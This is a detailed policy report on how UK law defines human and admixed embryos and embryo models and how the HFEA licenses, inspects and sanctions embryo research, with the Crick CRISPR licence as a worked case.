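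Anyone who makes or keeps an embryo that mixes human and animal material needs a licence, and nobody may place one in a woman or an animal. The 14-day rule applies as it does to other embryos. The limit is much shorter for one old laboratory test, in which scientists check human sperm by mixing them with hamster eggs. They must destroy the result by the two-cell stage.

Parliament thus avoided deciding whether these embryos are human. It gave them a separate name and applied the human limit anyway, much as the Warnock Committee had recommended a limit without settling what an embryo is. The approach works well for the first four kinds, which anyone can identify from the laboratory's records. The fifth depends on the word "predominant", for which the section sets no numerical threshold. A pig embryo with a few human cells would presumably fall outside the category, but some mixtures between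 that and an even split could be disputed.

The old definition was too narrow here too, or at least too vague for the regulator to rely on. This time Parliament also allowed for unforeseen developments. Ministers can amend the five descriptions, with the approval of both Houses, but cannot repeal them. According to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, ministers could also restrict how long scientists keep admixed embryos, for instance by shortening the 14-day limit.

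### An embryo from a terminated pregnancy

Tyser, Mahammadov, Nakanoh and colleagues, working in England, studied a 16-to-19-day-old human embryo, which at first sight seemed to break the 14-day rule. They mapped which genes were active in its cells and found that it already had red blood cells and the precursors of eggs or sperm but had not begun to form nervous tissue.

They had not, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Could Research on 16-19 Day Human Embryo provide Insight into Ban*. The embryo came, with consent, from the Human Developmental Biology Resource, a tissue bank that collects material from terminated pregnancies. The HFE Act covers only live embryos, so this one fell outside it because it was dead, not because it had developed in a womb. The Human Tissue Act 2004 governs research on dead embryos. Bristows notes that a scientist who kept an embryo from a terminated pregnancy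 alive in a dish would need an HFEA licence and would have to stop at the primitive streak.

This definition leaves out dead embryos because the 14-day rule limits how long scientists may keep an embryo developing, and a dead embryo is not developing. Someone who thinks that a 17-day embryo deserves protection whatever its condition will find the definition too narrow. A second Act covers what the first leaves out and uses the same definition of an embryo, so the two leave no gap that anyone has had to fix.

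The word "live" also lets scientists go on examining an embryo for years if they preserve it chemically, and so kill it, before the limit. The Human Tissue Act cannot supply more specimens, however. Bristows calls one specimen perfectly preserved and thinks similar ones will very rarely become available.

### How close embryo models come

That scarcity is one reason scientists build embryo models, which they grow from stem cells without fertilisation. A laboratory can make them in large numbers and start from the cells of a patient with a particular disease. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, 2026), a consensus paper from researchers in the field, describes two kinds that laboratories can now make reliably.

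A *blastoid* imitates the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that an embryo forms at about day 5 or 6. It contains the blastocyst's three types of cell, but always too few of the type that forms the yolk sac. A *gastruloid* imitates part of the embryo between about day 14 and day 21. It can form the beginnings of a spine and a primitive heart, but it lacks the tissues that would become the placenta and cannot develop into a whole embryo.

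Freethinkers International's *Why lab-grown human embryo models are not yet the real thing* (2026) summarises a University of Sydney study in *Cell Systems* that tested how closely blastoids resemble human embryos. The team built a reference map from more than 14,000 profiles of single cells from human embryos and compared it with the products of four leading methods. None of the four produced a perfect copy of a blastocyst. Some reproduced the three cell types fairly well, while others missed some types or produced cells that matched no known stage of development.

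Models of the whole embryo at later stages are cruder. Those made from mouse cells have reached the equivalent of day 8.5 of a mouse's development, with beating hearts and the rudiments of a brain, but they have structural defects. Martinez Arias and colleagues report that those made from human cells have got no further than the very start of gastrulation, at about day 14, and that only a small share of attempts succeed. A few groups have grown human blastoids further and seen some later features, but nothing comparable to the mouse models. Monkey blastoids have recently gone through something like gastrulation without forming organs, which suggests human ones might eventually do so too.

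Laboratories can already use gastruloids, which few people would call embryos, to study events that occur after day 14 of development. The models that most resemble a whole embryo mostly imitate stages well before that limit. It will be harder to decide whether a model legally counts as an embryo when it both resembles a whole embryo and reaches the later stages.

### Models in British and Australian law

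British scientists currently treat embryo models as outside the HFE Act. The Act's wording partly supports this, because the phrase about other processes "capable of resulting in an embryo" refers to an egg, and a model starts from stem cells.

Structures grown from stem cells may not stay outside the legal definition of an embryo. According to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, the new definition was meant to cover all live human embryos "regardless of the manner of their creation". Parliament chose this wording to make sure it covered clones. The same wording would cover a structure grown from stem cells if it became enough like an embryo to count as one in the ordinary sense, and the Quintavalle case suggests that judges would not exclude it because of its unusual origin.

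In an article for the Progress Educational Trust, the chair of a Nuffield Council on Bioethics working group lists three ways the law could come to treat embryo models as embryos. The HFEA could adopt a broader definition, a court could decide that a model is an embryo, or ministers could add models by regulations. Any of these could come too late to prevent unethical work or so early that it stops useful work, and a scientist planning a five-year project can't tell which to expect.

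For now Britain relies on a voluntary code, which the trust and Cambridge Reproduction, a research network, published in July 2024. Under the code, an oversight committee decides project by project how long scientists may grow their models, and nobody may transfer one to a womb. When the working group reported that November, it was still calling for the committee and a public register to be set up. The code has no legal force of its own and depends on universities and funders to make scientists follow it, so a private company that pays for its own research has the least reason to comply.

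In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many countries follow, divided embryo models into "integrated" ones, which include the tissues that support an embryo, and "non-integrated" ones, which do not. It required full review only for integrated models, because only they seemed able to develop much further. Some models classed as non-integrated then developed complex features. The drafters of the British code rejected the distinction for that reason, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Complexity without ethics*, and the ISSCR dropped it in 2025. Its current guidelines call for a local committee to review all research on embryo models except the simplest, such as flat patterns of cells, with more scrutiny for more complex models. They rule out transferring a model to a womb or trying to grow one to viability in an artificial womb.

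The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks that voluntary rules may not be enough in the long run. In 2026 it again asked the government to amend the HFE Act in three ways:

1. State that embryo models and embryos are distinct for regulatory purposes.
2. Put the ethical "red lines" into law, such as a ban on implanting a model in a human or an animal for reproduction.
3. Create a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which regulators and scientists find out which models need control and what kind.

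The first of these amendments needs an Act of Parliament, because ministers can only add to the definition. It would give scientists the certainty they lack. It would also bring back the kind of origin test that failed in 2001, this time to keep models out of the Act. If models became indistinguishable from embryos, the law would treat the two differently because of how they were made. The council relies on the other two amendments to deal with that. As an interim backstop, it has also proposed that no model should develop beyond the equivalent of a 56-day embryo.

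Australia shows what can happen when the definition is too wide. Martinez Arias and colleagues report that some embryo models meet the existing legal criteria for an embryo there, so laboratories may grow human blastoids for no more than 14 days. The time limit should do little to restrict research, since no human blastoid does anything very useful after that. The bigger problem is that laboratories must treat a dish of stem cells with the full set of restrictions designed for donated embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that the Australian interpretation has "effectively halted" the research, but it gives no count of abandoned projects and is using the example to argue for its own amendments. Some work has clearly continued, since the comparison of blastoid methods came from Sydney.

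France has chosen a middle course, letting scientists grow integrated models to the equivalent of day 28. Advisory councils in Sweden and the Netherlands have proposed the same limit, and the Dutch council would also class some models as embryos.

The British definition may be too narrow or too wide for embryo models, depending on how a court reads it. Neither Parliament nor a court has settled this, and the code is only a stopgap.

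### Origin, structure or capacity

These cases involve three ways a legislature can decide what a limit should cover: by how the thing was made, by what it is like, or by what it can do.

Origin is the easiest criterion to check, because an inspector can learn from the laboratory's records whether anyone mixed an egg and sperm, without making a judgment about biology. But the test works only for methods the drafters know about, and within two decades both clones and part-animal embryos fell outside it.

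Origin may still matter morally. Martinez Arias and colleagues point out that an embryo model has no intended parents and that nobody creates one to have a child. For some people, part of an embryo's value comes from its place in a family's plans. This argument is weaker when models are compared with embryos that scientists create purely for research, because those embryos have no intended parents either and the HFE Act still protects them.

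Those who prefer a test based on structure think that like cases should be treated alike. BMJ's *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (2026) argues that a model that reproduces the morally relevant features of an embryo has the same moral status, even if it is called a model. The article accepts that the two might still need different regulations. De Graeff and De Proost dispute that the two are morally equivalent in *On the moral (in)equivalence of human embryos and stem cell-derived embryo models* (2025).

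In practice, it is hard to decide how closely a model must resemble an embryo to count as one. Many people care about an embryo because of what it could become, so the natural test is whether a model could become a baby. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* accepts that a model with that potential would matter as much as an embryo, but explains why it would be hard to identify. We know that human embryos can become babies because so many have, but nobody can be sure what a newly invented model can become until someone lets it develop, which the limit is supposed to prevent.

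Martinez Arias and colleagues describe a way round this, which its supporters call a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging machine intelligence. Scientists would check whether the human model develops accurately up to the legal limit, and whether equivalent models in several other species, especially monkeys, produce living, fertile animals. If both were true, the law might treat the human model as an embryo. The test is sensible but slow, and it would not count a human model as an embryo until its animal counterparts had succeeded. Mouse and primate blastoids have so far failed even to implant successfully.

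A scientist could also avoid a definition based on structural completeness by leaving out the tissue that forms the placenta and using a machine to perform the same functions. Martinez Arias and colleagues therefore want any new definition to take into account the equipment around the cells as well as the cells.

A test of capacity would protect a thing once it could feel pain or be aware. This test has the clearest moral basis, because almost everyone agrees that pain matters, whatever feels it. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* uses it to argue for a period in which scientists could study embryonic nerve tissue, after it starts to form but before any such capacity appears. The paper addresses this argument only to people who judge an embryo by its present capacities. People who object because the embryo is human or could become a person will not be persuaded.

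Capacity is also the hardest of the three to measure. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* (Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues, 2026) reviews the estimates for a human foetus. Many scientists think that pain requires a working connection to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which forms at about 22 to 24 weeks. Others would set the point at 12 to 18 weeks, when the first nerve fibres reach the tissue beneath the cortex. Simple sensitivity to touch appears at about eight weeks. The latest of these estimates is three times the earliest, even though scientists have studied foetal development for decades. Nobody knows the minimum needed in an embryo model, where some parts may be missing and others may develop out of order. A regulator of brain emulation would face the same difficulty.

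### Judging features instead of defining an embryo

Moris and colleagues propose to stop asking whether a model is an embryo. They start by explaining why a limit in days cannot work for models. A model may skip fertilisation and implantation, develop at an unpredictable speed, or contain only some of the tissues an embryo would have at the same age. After ten days in a dish, it might match an embryo at day 10, at day 20 or at no stage.

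Instead, a review committee would consider several features together: the model's stage of development, how far it combines different organ systems into one body, whether it could develop into a foetus, and whether it could form working nerve circuits. It would also consider features that worry the public, such as a beating heart, fingers or the beginnings of a face, even if these have no moral importance in themselves. A model with more of these features would need a stronger scientific justification, and a scientist who could use a simpler model would have to do so.

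The proposal combines all three ways of defining an embryo, with most weight on structure and capacity. It also covers some ways a scientist might try to evade the rules, such as building in a genetic "kill switch" to stop a model from developing, or growing it in anaesthetic so that it could not feel. Moris and colleagues warn that these methods would raise a new question, because suppressing a capacity is different from never having it. Warnock had rejected pain as the sole test for embryos partly because of anaesthetics.

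The proposal gives up the clarity of a fixed limit. Moris and colleagues fairly complain that existing guidelines call for oversight "proportionate to the complexity of the model" without explaining how to measure complexity. Yet they don't weight the features on their own list, and they insist that none should serve as a cut-off. Two committees could therefore apply the list to the same model and disagree. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models*, published in *Cell* in January 2026, would instead base oversight on a single fixed limit.

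Part of the proposal by Moris and colleagues would restore some of the lost clarity. Scientists would have to name an endpoint in their application, such as the appearance of a certain type of cell, and explain how and how often they would check for it. They would need a new review to go further. The committee would use its judgement in accepting the endpoint, but after that an inspector would only have to check whether the laboratory had passed it. Each project would have its own bright-line limit, but the limits could differ between projects, and the public would have to read a project's application to know its limit.

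## How a research project gets a licence

Moris and colleagues propose requiring scientists who grow embryo models to name an endpoint in advance and defend it to a committee. Scientists who use real embryos in Britain already have to do much the same. Each licence covers a single project. A laboratory licensed to study implantation needs a second licence to use its embryos to develop a genetic test.

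### Preparing the application

The applicant first submits an enquiry form. The HFEA then assigns an inspector to advise the applicant on what a licence requires, according to the government guidance page *Human fertilisation and embryology licence*. The HFEA therefore learns about a project, and can influence it, before receiving an application.

Every application names a "person responsible", usually the lead scientist, who supervises the work and is legally accountable for it. The HFEA's Code of Practice (2023) sets out the role's duties, such as ensuring that everyone working under the licence has the right character, training and experience. A new person responsible must first complete the HFEA's entry programme.

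The HFEA's *General Directions 0008* (2024) list the documents that applicants must attach, including a floor plan of the laboratory, the leaflets and consent forms for donors, a self-assessment questionnaire and proof that a research ethics committee has approved the project. The HFEA will not normally consider an incomplete application. The ethics committee is independent of the HFEA and is usually one of the National Health Service committees that also review studies on patients. Imperial College London's procedure *HFEA License Applications* (2024) tells the college's staff to get this approval before they apply for the licence.

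The research plan has to explain why animal embryos or other kinds of cell would not be suitable, and account for the number of embryos involved. The HFEA (2000) introduced forms that required the number of embryos a project received, used and created, with separate figures for each clinic that supplied them. The forms also required the aims and methods from any grant application, presumably so that staff could check that the scientists had described the project to their funder in the same way.

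The plan must also have a clear experimental endpoint, and the laboratory must keep records that an inspector can check against the plan. The HFEA's *Embryo research project summaries* list some of these endpoints. A Manchester project grows embryos to day 8, two others grow them to day 13, and one at the Babraham Institute near Cambridge aims for day 14, which leaves no margin before the 14-day limit.

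### Peer review and inspection

The HFEA sends each application to outside scientists. According to its *Embryo research in the UK* (2011), the HFEA asks them whether the project fits a purpose the law allows, how important it is in its field, whether anyone has done it before, and whether it justifies using human embryos. Reviewers also tend to raise whether the experiment is likely to work, though the HFEA does not ask them this directly.

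Before the HFEA grants or renews a licence, inspectors visit the laboratory and write a report, but they do not decide whether to grant or renew it. The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) provide for a Licence Committee, drawn from the authority's members, and an Executive Licensing Panel, made up of its staff.

In 2011 the HFEA said that a lay member always chaired the committee that dealt with research, so that scientists' interests would not unduly influence it. The Warnock Report had asked for strong lay representation for the same reason. A scientist from another field can still count as lay, because the rules on professional interest cover only doctors and people who handle embryos or fund research on them.

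### The two statutory tests

Schedule 2 of the HFE Act sets two tests, and a project has to pass both. Under the purpose test, the work must appear to the HFEA to be "necessary or desirable" for at least one of eight purposes:

- increasing knowledge about serious diseases and other serious medical conditions
- developing treatments for them
- increasing knowledge about the causes of other congenital conditions
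- advancing the treatment of infertility
- increasing knowledge about the causes of miscarriage
- developing more effective contraception
- developing ways to detect genetic, chromosomal or mitochondrial abnormalities in embryos before implantation
- increasing knowledge about how embryos develop

Parliament allowed five of these purposes in 1990. Regulations in 2001 added the two on serious disease and the last one, on development, which seems broad enough to cover almost any competent embryo experiment. In 2010 the HFEA relied on the development purpose, alone or with other purposes, for 18 of the 24 projects then under licence.

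The necessity test is stricter, because the HFEA must be satisfied that any use of human embryos is *necessary* for the research, not just desirable. Suppose a team wants to know whether a common drug damages embryos in their first week. The project would easily pass the purpose test, since it might explain some miscarriages. But if the drug acts on a process that works identically in mice, the team could use mouse embryos instead, and the HFEA would have to refuse a licence.

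How much the test excludes depends on how the scientist frames the research question. A scientist who asks how a certain protein works may well be able to use mice, but one who asks how it works *in human embryos* has made human embryos necessary by definition. The reviewers' questions about importance and novelty help, because the applicant must then explain why the question is worth asking about human embryos.

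The test also gets harder to pass as the alternatives improve. A current project at the Living Systems Institute in Exeter compares embryo models with real embryos to find out how good the models are. If the models are very good, other teams will find it harder to show that they need embryos.

### Creating embryos for research

A laboratory licensed to use donated embryos must ask separately for permission to make new ones. Its scientists must show what the Nuffield Council on Bioethics calls an exceptional need, one that surplus embryos from fertility treatment cannot meet.

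The clearest cases for creating embryos for research are studies of fertilisation, because surplus embryos are already past that stage. A team in Edinburgh works on preserving the fertility of children who have cancer treatment. It wants to know whether eggs grown to maturity in the laboratory can be fertilised, and whether sperm that develop in transplanted testicular tissue can fertilise an egg. The team can only find out by attempting fertilisation, which produces an embryo if it succeeds. If the law forbade this, the first test would be during the treatment of a patient hoping for a child.

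That argument would not have satisfied the four members of the Warnock Committee who dissented only on creating embryos for research, because they objected to the act itself, however good the reason for it.

Few projects create embryos. In 2010 four did, making 174 between them, while patients donated 6,462. The number created may be low because the HFEA applies the higher bar strictly, or just because surplus embryos were plentiful that year and donated eggs are always scarce.

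### What the committee can and cannot decide

The committee has a good deal of discretion within the two tests. It can consider whether the person responsible is suitable, whether the number of embryos is justified, whether another technique would do, and whether donors will understand the leaflets. It can attach conditions or grant a shorter licence than the applicant asked for.

Other things are outside its power, however strong the science. No research licence can authorise anyone to:

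- keep or use an embryo past the 14-day limit
- place an embryo from the research in a woman
- place a human embryo in an animal
- carry out more than one project
- continue for more than three years without a new decision

This is the split between questions of value and questions of evidence that the Warnock Committee proposed.

### Refusal, renewal and fees

If the committee intends to refuse, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires the HFEA to give its reasons first, and the applicant has 28 days to ask to make representations. After a refusal, the applicant can require a separate appeals committee to decide the application afresh. The applicant can then appeal to the High Court, or in Scotland to the Court of Session, but only on points of law. Only the applicant has these rights, so someone who thinks the HFEA should have refused a licence can only ask a court to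 review whether the decision was lawful.

A research licence lasts up to three years. The HFEA says it examines a renewal as closely as a first application. Scientists need a variation of the licence, with ethics approval for it, to add a new purpose partway through.

Projects can still change a great deal over several renewals, so the rule of one licence per project restrains a laboratory only if someone is strict about what counts as one project. In 2016 Lord Alton, a long-standing opponent of embryo research, asked the government how the current aim of a Newcastle project known as R0152, improving fertility treatment, related to the purpose in its original application (UKPOL, *Lord Alton of Liverpool*, 2016). The Licence Committee had said it was satisfied that the revised objectives fitted the licence. Lord Alton had reason to ask, because by 2010 R0152 was already a merger of three earlier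 projects, and that year it received 2,395 donated embryos, more than a third of the national total.

The HFEA sets the application fee. In the mid-2000s it proposed raising the fee for a research project from £200 to £6,000, because government policy was that regulated bodies should pay the full cost of regulation. Scientists warned that the increase would stifle research, as Nordling reported in *UK stem cell research 'at risk'*. The HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) describes a review of all its fees, due to finish in early 2027, which is meant to set them at a level that recovers the full cost of its regulatory work.

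### A worked case: gene editing at the Crick

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to renew the licence for project R0162 and to add CRISPR-Cas9, a technique in which a short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen gene and the enzyme cuts it. She was already the person responsible for the project, which had been running since 2005. According to the Academy of Medical Sciences, in *HFEA decides in favour of genetic editing application*, this was Britain's first request to edit the genomes of human embryos.

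Niakan wanted to know which genes a human embryo needs during its first seven days. She planned to disable one gene at a time, starting with *OCT4*, and see what went wrong. Mouse embryos that lack *OCT4* do not form the cells that give rise to the body, but her group had found that the timing of the gene's activity is different in humans. The team would perfect the method in stem cells before using it on any embryo.

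The inspectors came on 20 October. Their report, which the HFEA published with the minutes as *Licence Committee* (2016), was favourable. But they noticed that an incubator for the new work had no lock and stood in a room shared with other research groups. Niakan promised not to use the incubator until it had a lock.

The report also lists 736 embryos received by the laboratory under the expiring three-year licence, of which it had thawed 367 and found 118 good enough to use. Elsewhere the report gives a figure of 149 used in 2014 alone, so the two figures cannot be counting the same thing, but nobody at the meeting seems to have raised this. For the gene editing, Niakan estimated how many embryos she would need at each stage, and would move on only if the previous stage had worked. The committee was satisfied with her numbers, but the minutes do not include them.

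Two scientists reviewed the application, and both raised concerns. The first doubted that the team could get enough normal embryos at the one-cell stage, when editing works best, and initially did not support the research. The second asked whether the design kept the number of embryos to a minimum, whether too many were dying when thawed, and whether the team had enough experience. This reviewer also suggested silencing genes with RNA interference, which blocks a gene's message without cutting its DNA. Niakan replied to both at length.

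The Licence Committee met on 14 January 2016. Its four members included a bishop, and its chair was Andy Greenfield, a research scientist at the Medical Research Council's Harwell Institute. The committee sided with Niakan on the objection about technique, because CRISPR had proved efficient and precise in other studies. It decided that the objection about the supply of embryos concerned feasibility and should not affect whether it renewed the licence.

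The second answer is less convincing. The Act's test is whether the research needs embryos, and an experiment that will probably fail still needs them. But a failed experiment destroys embryos and produces very little knowledge, and people who worry about the special status of embryos would most want a regulator to prevent that. Niakan's step-by-step plan reduced the problem, because an early failure would have stopped the work before it used many embryos.

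The committee found that human embryos were necessary because some gene products the team wanted to study are absent from mouse embryos at the same stage, human development differs from that of other animals in several respects, and stem cells cannot reproduce everything an early embryo does. The committee accepted three of the eight purposes: treating serious disease, treating infertility and understanding development. For the first two, the minutes record only that benefits might come in the long term.

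Niakan's application lacked ethics approval. The ethics committee had told her to wait until the HFEA had decided, but the HFEA's rules required ethics approval first. The ethics committee later agreed to take her application, but had not decided on it when the Licence Committee met. The legal adviser said that members could either adjourn or grant the licence with a condition. They renewed the licence for three years, on the condition that none of the new work could start until the ethics committee had approved it and the HFEA had seen proof. They also asked to see the project's annual data themselves and use it to decide any later application.

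The adviser also told them that they were free to refuse, but would have a heavier duty to explain any decision that looked inconsistent with earlier ones. This matters for any body that decides case by case, because each approval makes the next similar application a little harder to refuse. In embryo research, approvals still cannot go past the 14-day limit.

The HFEA announced the licence on 1 February 2016. Medical Xpress' *Britain allows first genetic modification of embryos* (2016) reported ethical concerns about "designer babies". The law already addressed part of this concern by barring anyone from putting an edited embryo from the project into a woman. The Science Media Centre quoted the director of Progress Educational Trust, who called the decision a victory for "level-headed regulation over moral panic".

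Norah Fogarty, Niakan and colleagues published the results in September 2017 as *Genome editing reveals a role for OCT4 in human embryogenesis* in *Nature*. They had edited 41 embryos. Most of those without a working *OCT4* gene failed to form a proper blastocyst, and the damage extended to the cells that would have made the placenta. Mouse embryos without the gene do form blastocysts, so experiments on mice would have given the wrong answer. The committee had therefore been right, at least for this gene, that the research needed human embryos. The first reviewer had also been too pessimistic about supply.

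### Does the HFEA ever say no?

The HFEA licenses few projects. Hansard's *HL Deb 07 February 1994 vol 551 cc110-2WA* (1994) records that it licensed 44 in its first two and a half years. In 2010, 24 projects were under licence. The HFEA's list had 18 in 2026, the same number as in late 2025, and six of those have nearly the same titles as they had in 2010.

Critics suspect that the HFEA approves nearly everything. *A briefing on the HFEA consultation*, from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute, describes a "noticeable gap" between official talk of respect for the embryo and the practice of helping people to experiment on it. The HFEA's defenders reply that weak projects drop out or improve before they reach the committee.

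There seems to be no published refusal rate that would settle this. The casework table in the HFEA's annual report counts the applications that went to its committees but doesn't give their outcomes. It lists three applications for new licences and 50 for renewals in 2025-26, compared with three and 24 the year before. These figures cover fertility clinics as well as research, so at most three new research projects can have reached a decision in either year. A refusal rate based on so few would vary widely from year to year, and most of the remaining casework is renewals for laboratories that the HFEA already knows.

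There is decent evidence that applications change during review. The HFEA wrote in 2011 that it often asked scientists for amendments. In the Crick case, reviewers got detailed answers from the applicant, and the committee did not let part of the work begin until another body had approved it. An applicant also needs an ethics committee's agreement, a clinic willing to recruit donors and usually a funder, any of which can stop a poor project before the HFEA has to.

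But there is little evidence that weak projects drop out. Most of the changes that the HFEA described in 2011 were to patient leaflets, which matter to donors but do not make an experiment better. Niakan's answers persuaded the committee, and the minutes give no sign that she had to scale down her plan. There is also no public record of scientists who give up after a discouraging conversation with an inspector. The HFEA could test its defenders' claim quite easily by publishing how many enquiries it receives each year, how many become applications, and how many of those are refused or withdrawn.

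Parliament chose broad purposes and a threshold of "necessary or desirable", so most serious embryo research is meant to pass, and a high approval rate would not show that the committee was failing. People who think too much of this research goes ahead mainly disagree with Schedule 2. A complaint against the HFEA itself would have to be that it accepts weak claims of necessity, and judging that requires reading the minutes of individual cases.

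### Is licensing slow?

In 2011 the HFEA said a decision on a research licence could take up to three months. In 2025-26 it took an average of 60 working days, or about 12 weeks, to tell the centre the result after an inspection. That was up from 54 the year before but within its target of 80.

Those averages somewhat understate how long it takes to get a research licence. They start at the inspection, which leaves out the months a scientist may spend on the ethics application, the forms and the donor leaflets. They also combine research with clinics, which are far more numerous and don't need peer review for a simple renewal. The HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025) counts only 19 research establishments among the 141 under licence. Progress Educational Trust (2023) complained that an HFEA consultation on inspection and licensing discussed only treatment centres, giving the impression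 that research was "an afterthought". The lack of separate figures for research tends to support this.

Niakan waited more than four months from her application to the announcement, including about 70 working days after the inspection. Her proposal was the most controversial embryo experiment Britain had yet considered. The wait did not interrupt her existing work, because her old licence ran until late March. Some of the uncertainty arose because two committees each expected the other to go first, a problem that faster work by the HFEA would not have solved.

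A scientist who applies early to renew a licence loses little from the delay. It matters more for a new project, whose staff may already be on fixed-term grants while they wait for permission to work on embryos. But 12 weeks is short compared with a three-year licence, and the HFEA could probably save applicants more time by agreeing a single timetable with the ethics committees than by speeding up its own process.

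## How laboratories are inspected and breaches punished

The HFE Act requires the HFEA to inspect licensed premises at least once every two years. A research licence lasts up to three years, so a laboratory normally has an interim inspection and another before renewal. The HFEA's page *The Francis Crick Institute*, for example, lists interim reports from November 2023 and renewal reports from April 2025. Inspectors sometimes come more often. In 2013, November 2014 and October 2015, they visited the laboratory where Niakan planned her gene-editing work.

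The HFEA leaves room in its schedule for extra inspections after an incident, a complaint or a whistleblower's tip, according to its board papers, *Authority meeting* (2026). The same papers record that sickness and maternity leave affected the inspection team in late 2025.

Inspections are often announced in advance, as the routine 2014 visit to Niakan's laboratory was. Inspectors can also arrive unannounced, usually because they already have a concern. The 105 inspections covered by the HFEA's *State of the fertility sector 2021 2022* included on-site visits, virtual inspections and combinations of the two.

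The HFEA would like to drop the two-year rule. *Modernising fertility law* (2023), its case for amending the Act, argues that the HFEA could then spend less time on compliant clinics and more on risky ones. That is reasonable for clinics, because patients complain when things go wrong and the HFEA can monitor birth rates without visiting. Research laboratories have no patients and send in their figures only once a year, so the HFEA would lose more by visiting them less often.

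If inspectors suspect a crime, the HFEA can ask a justice of the peace for a warrant to enter and search premises and seize materials. The warrant can cover any premises where someone may have committed an offence, including unlicensed ones.

### Following an embryo through the records

The HFEA's report of the October 2015 inspection shows how two inspectors checked the treatment of embryos from donation onwards.

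The inspectors first looked at how the clinic treated donors. Staff had to give patients information and offer them counselling before they consented, and could not pay them for their embryos. Patients also had to be able to discuss the project with someone not directly involved in their treatment. The laboratory kept clinical and research roles separate, which reduces the risk that a doctor will press a patient to donate.

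The laboratory could take stored embryos only from centres with an HFEA licence or a formal agreement with a licensed centre. Staff gave each embryo they used a unique label and ran a reminder system so that no embryo stayed in the freezer longer than the law or the donors allowed.

The culture log is the most important document for the 14-day rule. Staff recorded how they cultured and handled each embryo, and the laboratory regularly reviewed these records to make sure that no embryo went past the limit. Nobody could remove data from the records, which made it harder to hide a breach afterwards but would not have stopped someone from entering a false date.

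Once the experiment reaches its endpoint, the laboratory must destroy the embryo. Under the HFEA's Code of Practice, staff should do this with "appropriate sensitivity", but no method is prescribed, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. A team that has made stem cells from an embryo must deposit a sample in the UK Stem Cell Bank.

Each year the laboratory also sends the HFEA a return on its research and its use of embryos. In 2014 Niakan's project received 316 embryos and used 149, and 421 remained in storage. If no others left the freezer, the project must have started the year with 254:

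254 + 316 − 149 = 421

An inspector with the previous year's return could check this in a minute, and a shortfall would mean embryos were missing. Outsiders can't check it, because the published report omits the opening figure.

### How inspectors grade failings

Inspectors sort failings into three grades. A *critical* failing poses a significant direct risk of harm to a patient, a donor or an embryo, and the person responsible must deal with it immediately. A *major* failing poses an indirect risk, falls well short of a legal requirement, or shows that the person responsible has neglected a legal duty. Several smaller failings can also add up to a major one. Inspectors grade anything else that departs from good practice as *other*.

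Harm to an embryo is an odd test for a research laboratory, because the laboratory will destroy every embryo it uses. The test presumably covers only harm beyond what the licence and the donors allow.

In 2015 inspectors found one major failing at Niakan's laboratory, the missing ethics approval for gene editing, and none in the other two grades. The report sets out what she had to do, her reply and the inspectors' response. They did not count the incubator without a lock as a failing, because nobody was using it yet and the laboratory already controlled who could enter. After the 2013 visit, inspectors had recorded one problem under "other", which the laboratory corrected on time.

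Laboratories that make stem cells for treating patients also answer to the Human Tissue Authority (HTA), which has a similar system. The HTA's *Assisted Conception Unit inspection report* (2012) traces embryos from the donor's consent, through coded labels, to culture for no more than 14 days. The HTA grades shortfalls as critical, major or minor. Its report is "exception-based", meaning it lists only the standards the laboratory failed to meet. This saves time, but readers learn less about how inspectors checked the other standards.

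In 2023/24 the HFEA found 226 failings, six of them critical, across all the centres it licenses, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK fertility clinics safety improves despite major incident*. Most of the failings were presumably in clinics, which far outnumber research laboratories.

Research laboratories seldom face serious penalties. The HFEA's *Latest decisions on clinics* covers August 2025 to July 2026, when the HFEA did not refuse, suspend or revoke any research licence. It renewed nine, all for the full three years, granted two new ones for one year each, and let five laboratories continue after interim inspections. It postponed a decision on one laboratory's request to change its activities.

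### From a correction to a prison sentence

Inspectors use the HFEA's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* to help decide how to respond to a problem. They rate from 1 to 5 how likely the problem is to happen or recur, rate its impact on the same scale, and multiply the two ratings. They can then lower the score if the person responsible admits the problem and fixes it, or raise it if that person misleads inspectors or has broken the rules before.

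The possible responses, roughly in order of severity, are:

1. Inspectors tell the person responsible what to correct and by when.
2. They require progress reports, or make the person responsible repeat some of the HFEA's training.
3. Senior staff call an accountability meeting, agree a voluntary undertaking or commission an independent review.
4. The HFEA sends a warning letter or arranges an extra inspection, which may be unannounced.
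5. A licensing committee adds conditions to the licence.
6. A committee suspends the licence with immediate effect.
7. A committee revokes the licence or refuses to renew it.
8. The HFEA refers the case to the police.

The HFEA does not have to take these steps in order. A score below 10 normally leads to a correction, sometimes with closer monitoring or a new condition. A score of at least 20 indicates suspension, revocation or refusal, but senior staff must review the case before recommending any of these.

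Suppose an inspector reads a culture log and finds that a laboratory kept an embryo into its fifteenth day. The breach has already happened, so its likelihood could score 5. The impact is harder to score because the policy's examples, such as a failed freezer tank or a missing consent form for legal parenthood, come from fertility clinics. Keeping an embryo for an extra day harms no patient. If the inspector rated the impact as moderate, the total would be 15 and the laboratory might get a warning letter and new conditions. A major rating would bring the total to 20, and the laboratory could lose its licence. The policy also counts a loss of public confidence as a risk, which is a good reason to choose the higher score.

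Keeping an embryo past the limit is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine or both. An inspector who suspects an offence consults the director of compliance, who can recommend action to the chief executive. The chief executive then decides, with the authority's chair, whether to call in the police or apply for a warrant.

It is unclear whether anyone has ever been prosecuted for breaking the 14-day rule. The HFEA's enforcement policy and its list of recent decisions mention no such case, but neither is a record of court proceedings.

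### Why the HFEA wants other sanctions

The HFEA has few formal powers short of serious penalties. In an article for Progress Educational Trust, it explained that it can only add conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. The milder steps in its policy depend largely on the laboratory's cooperation, backed by the threat of harsher action.

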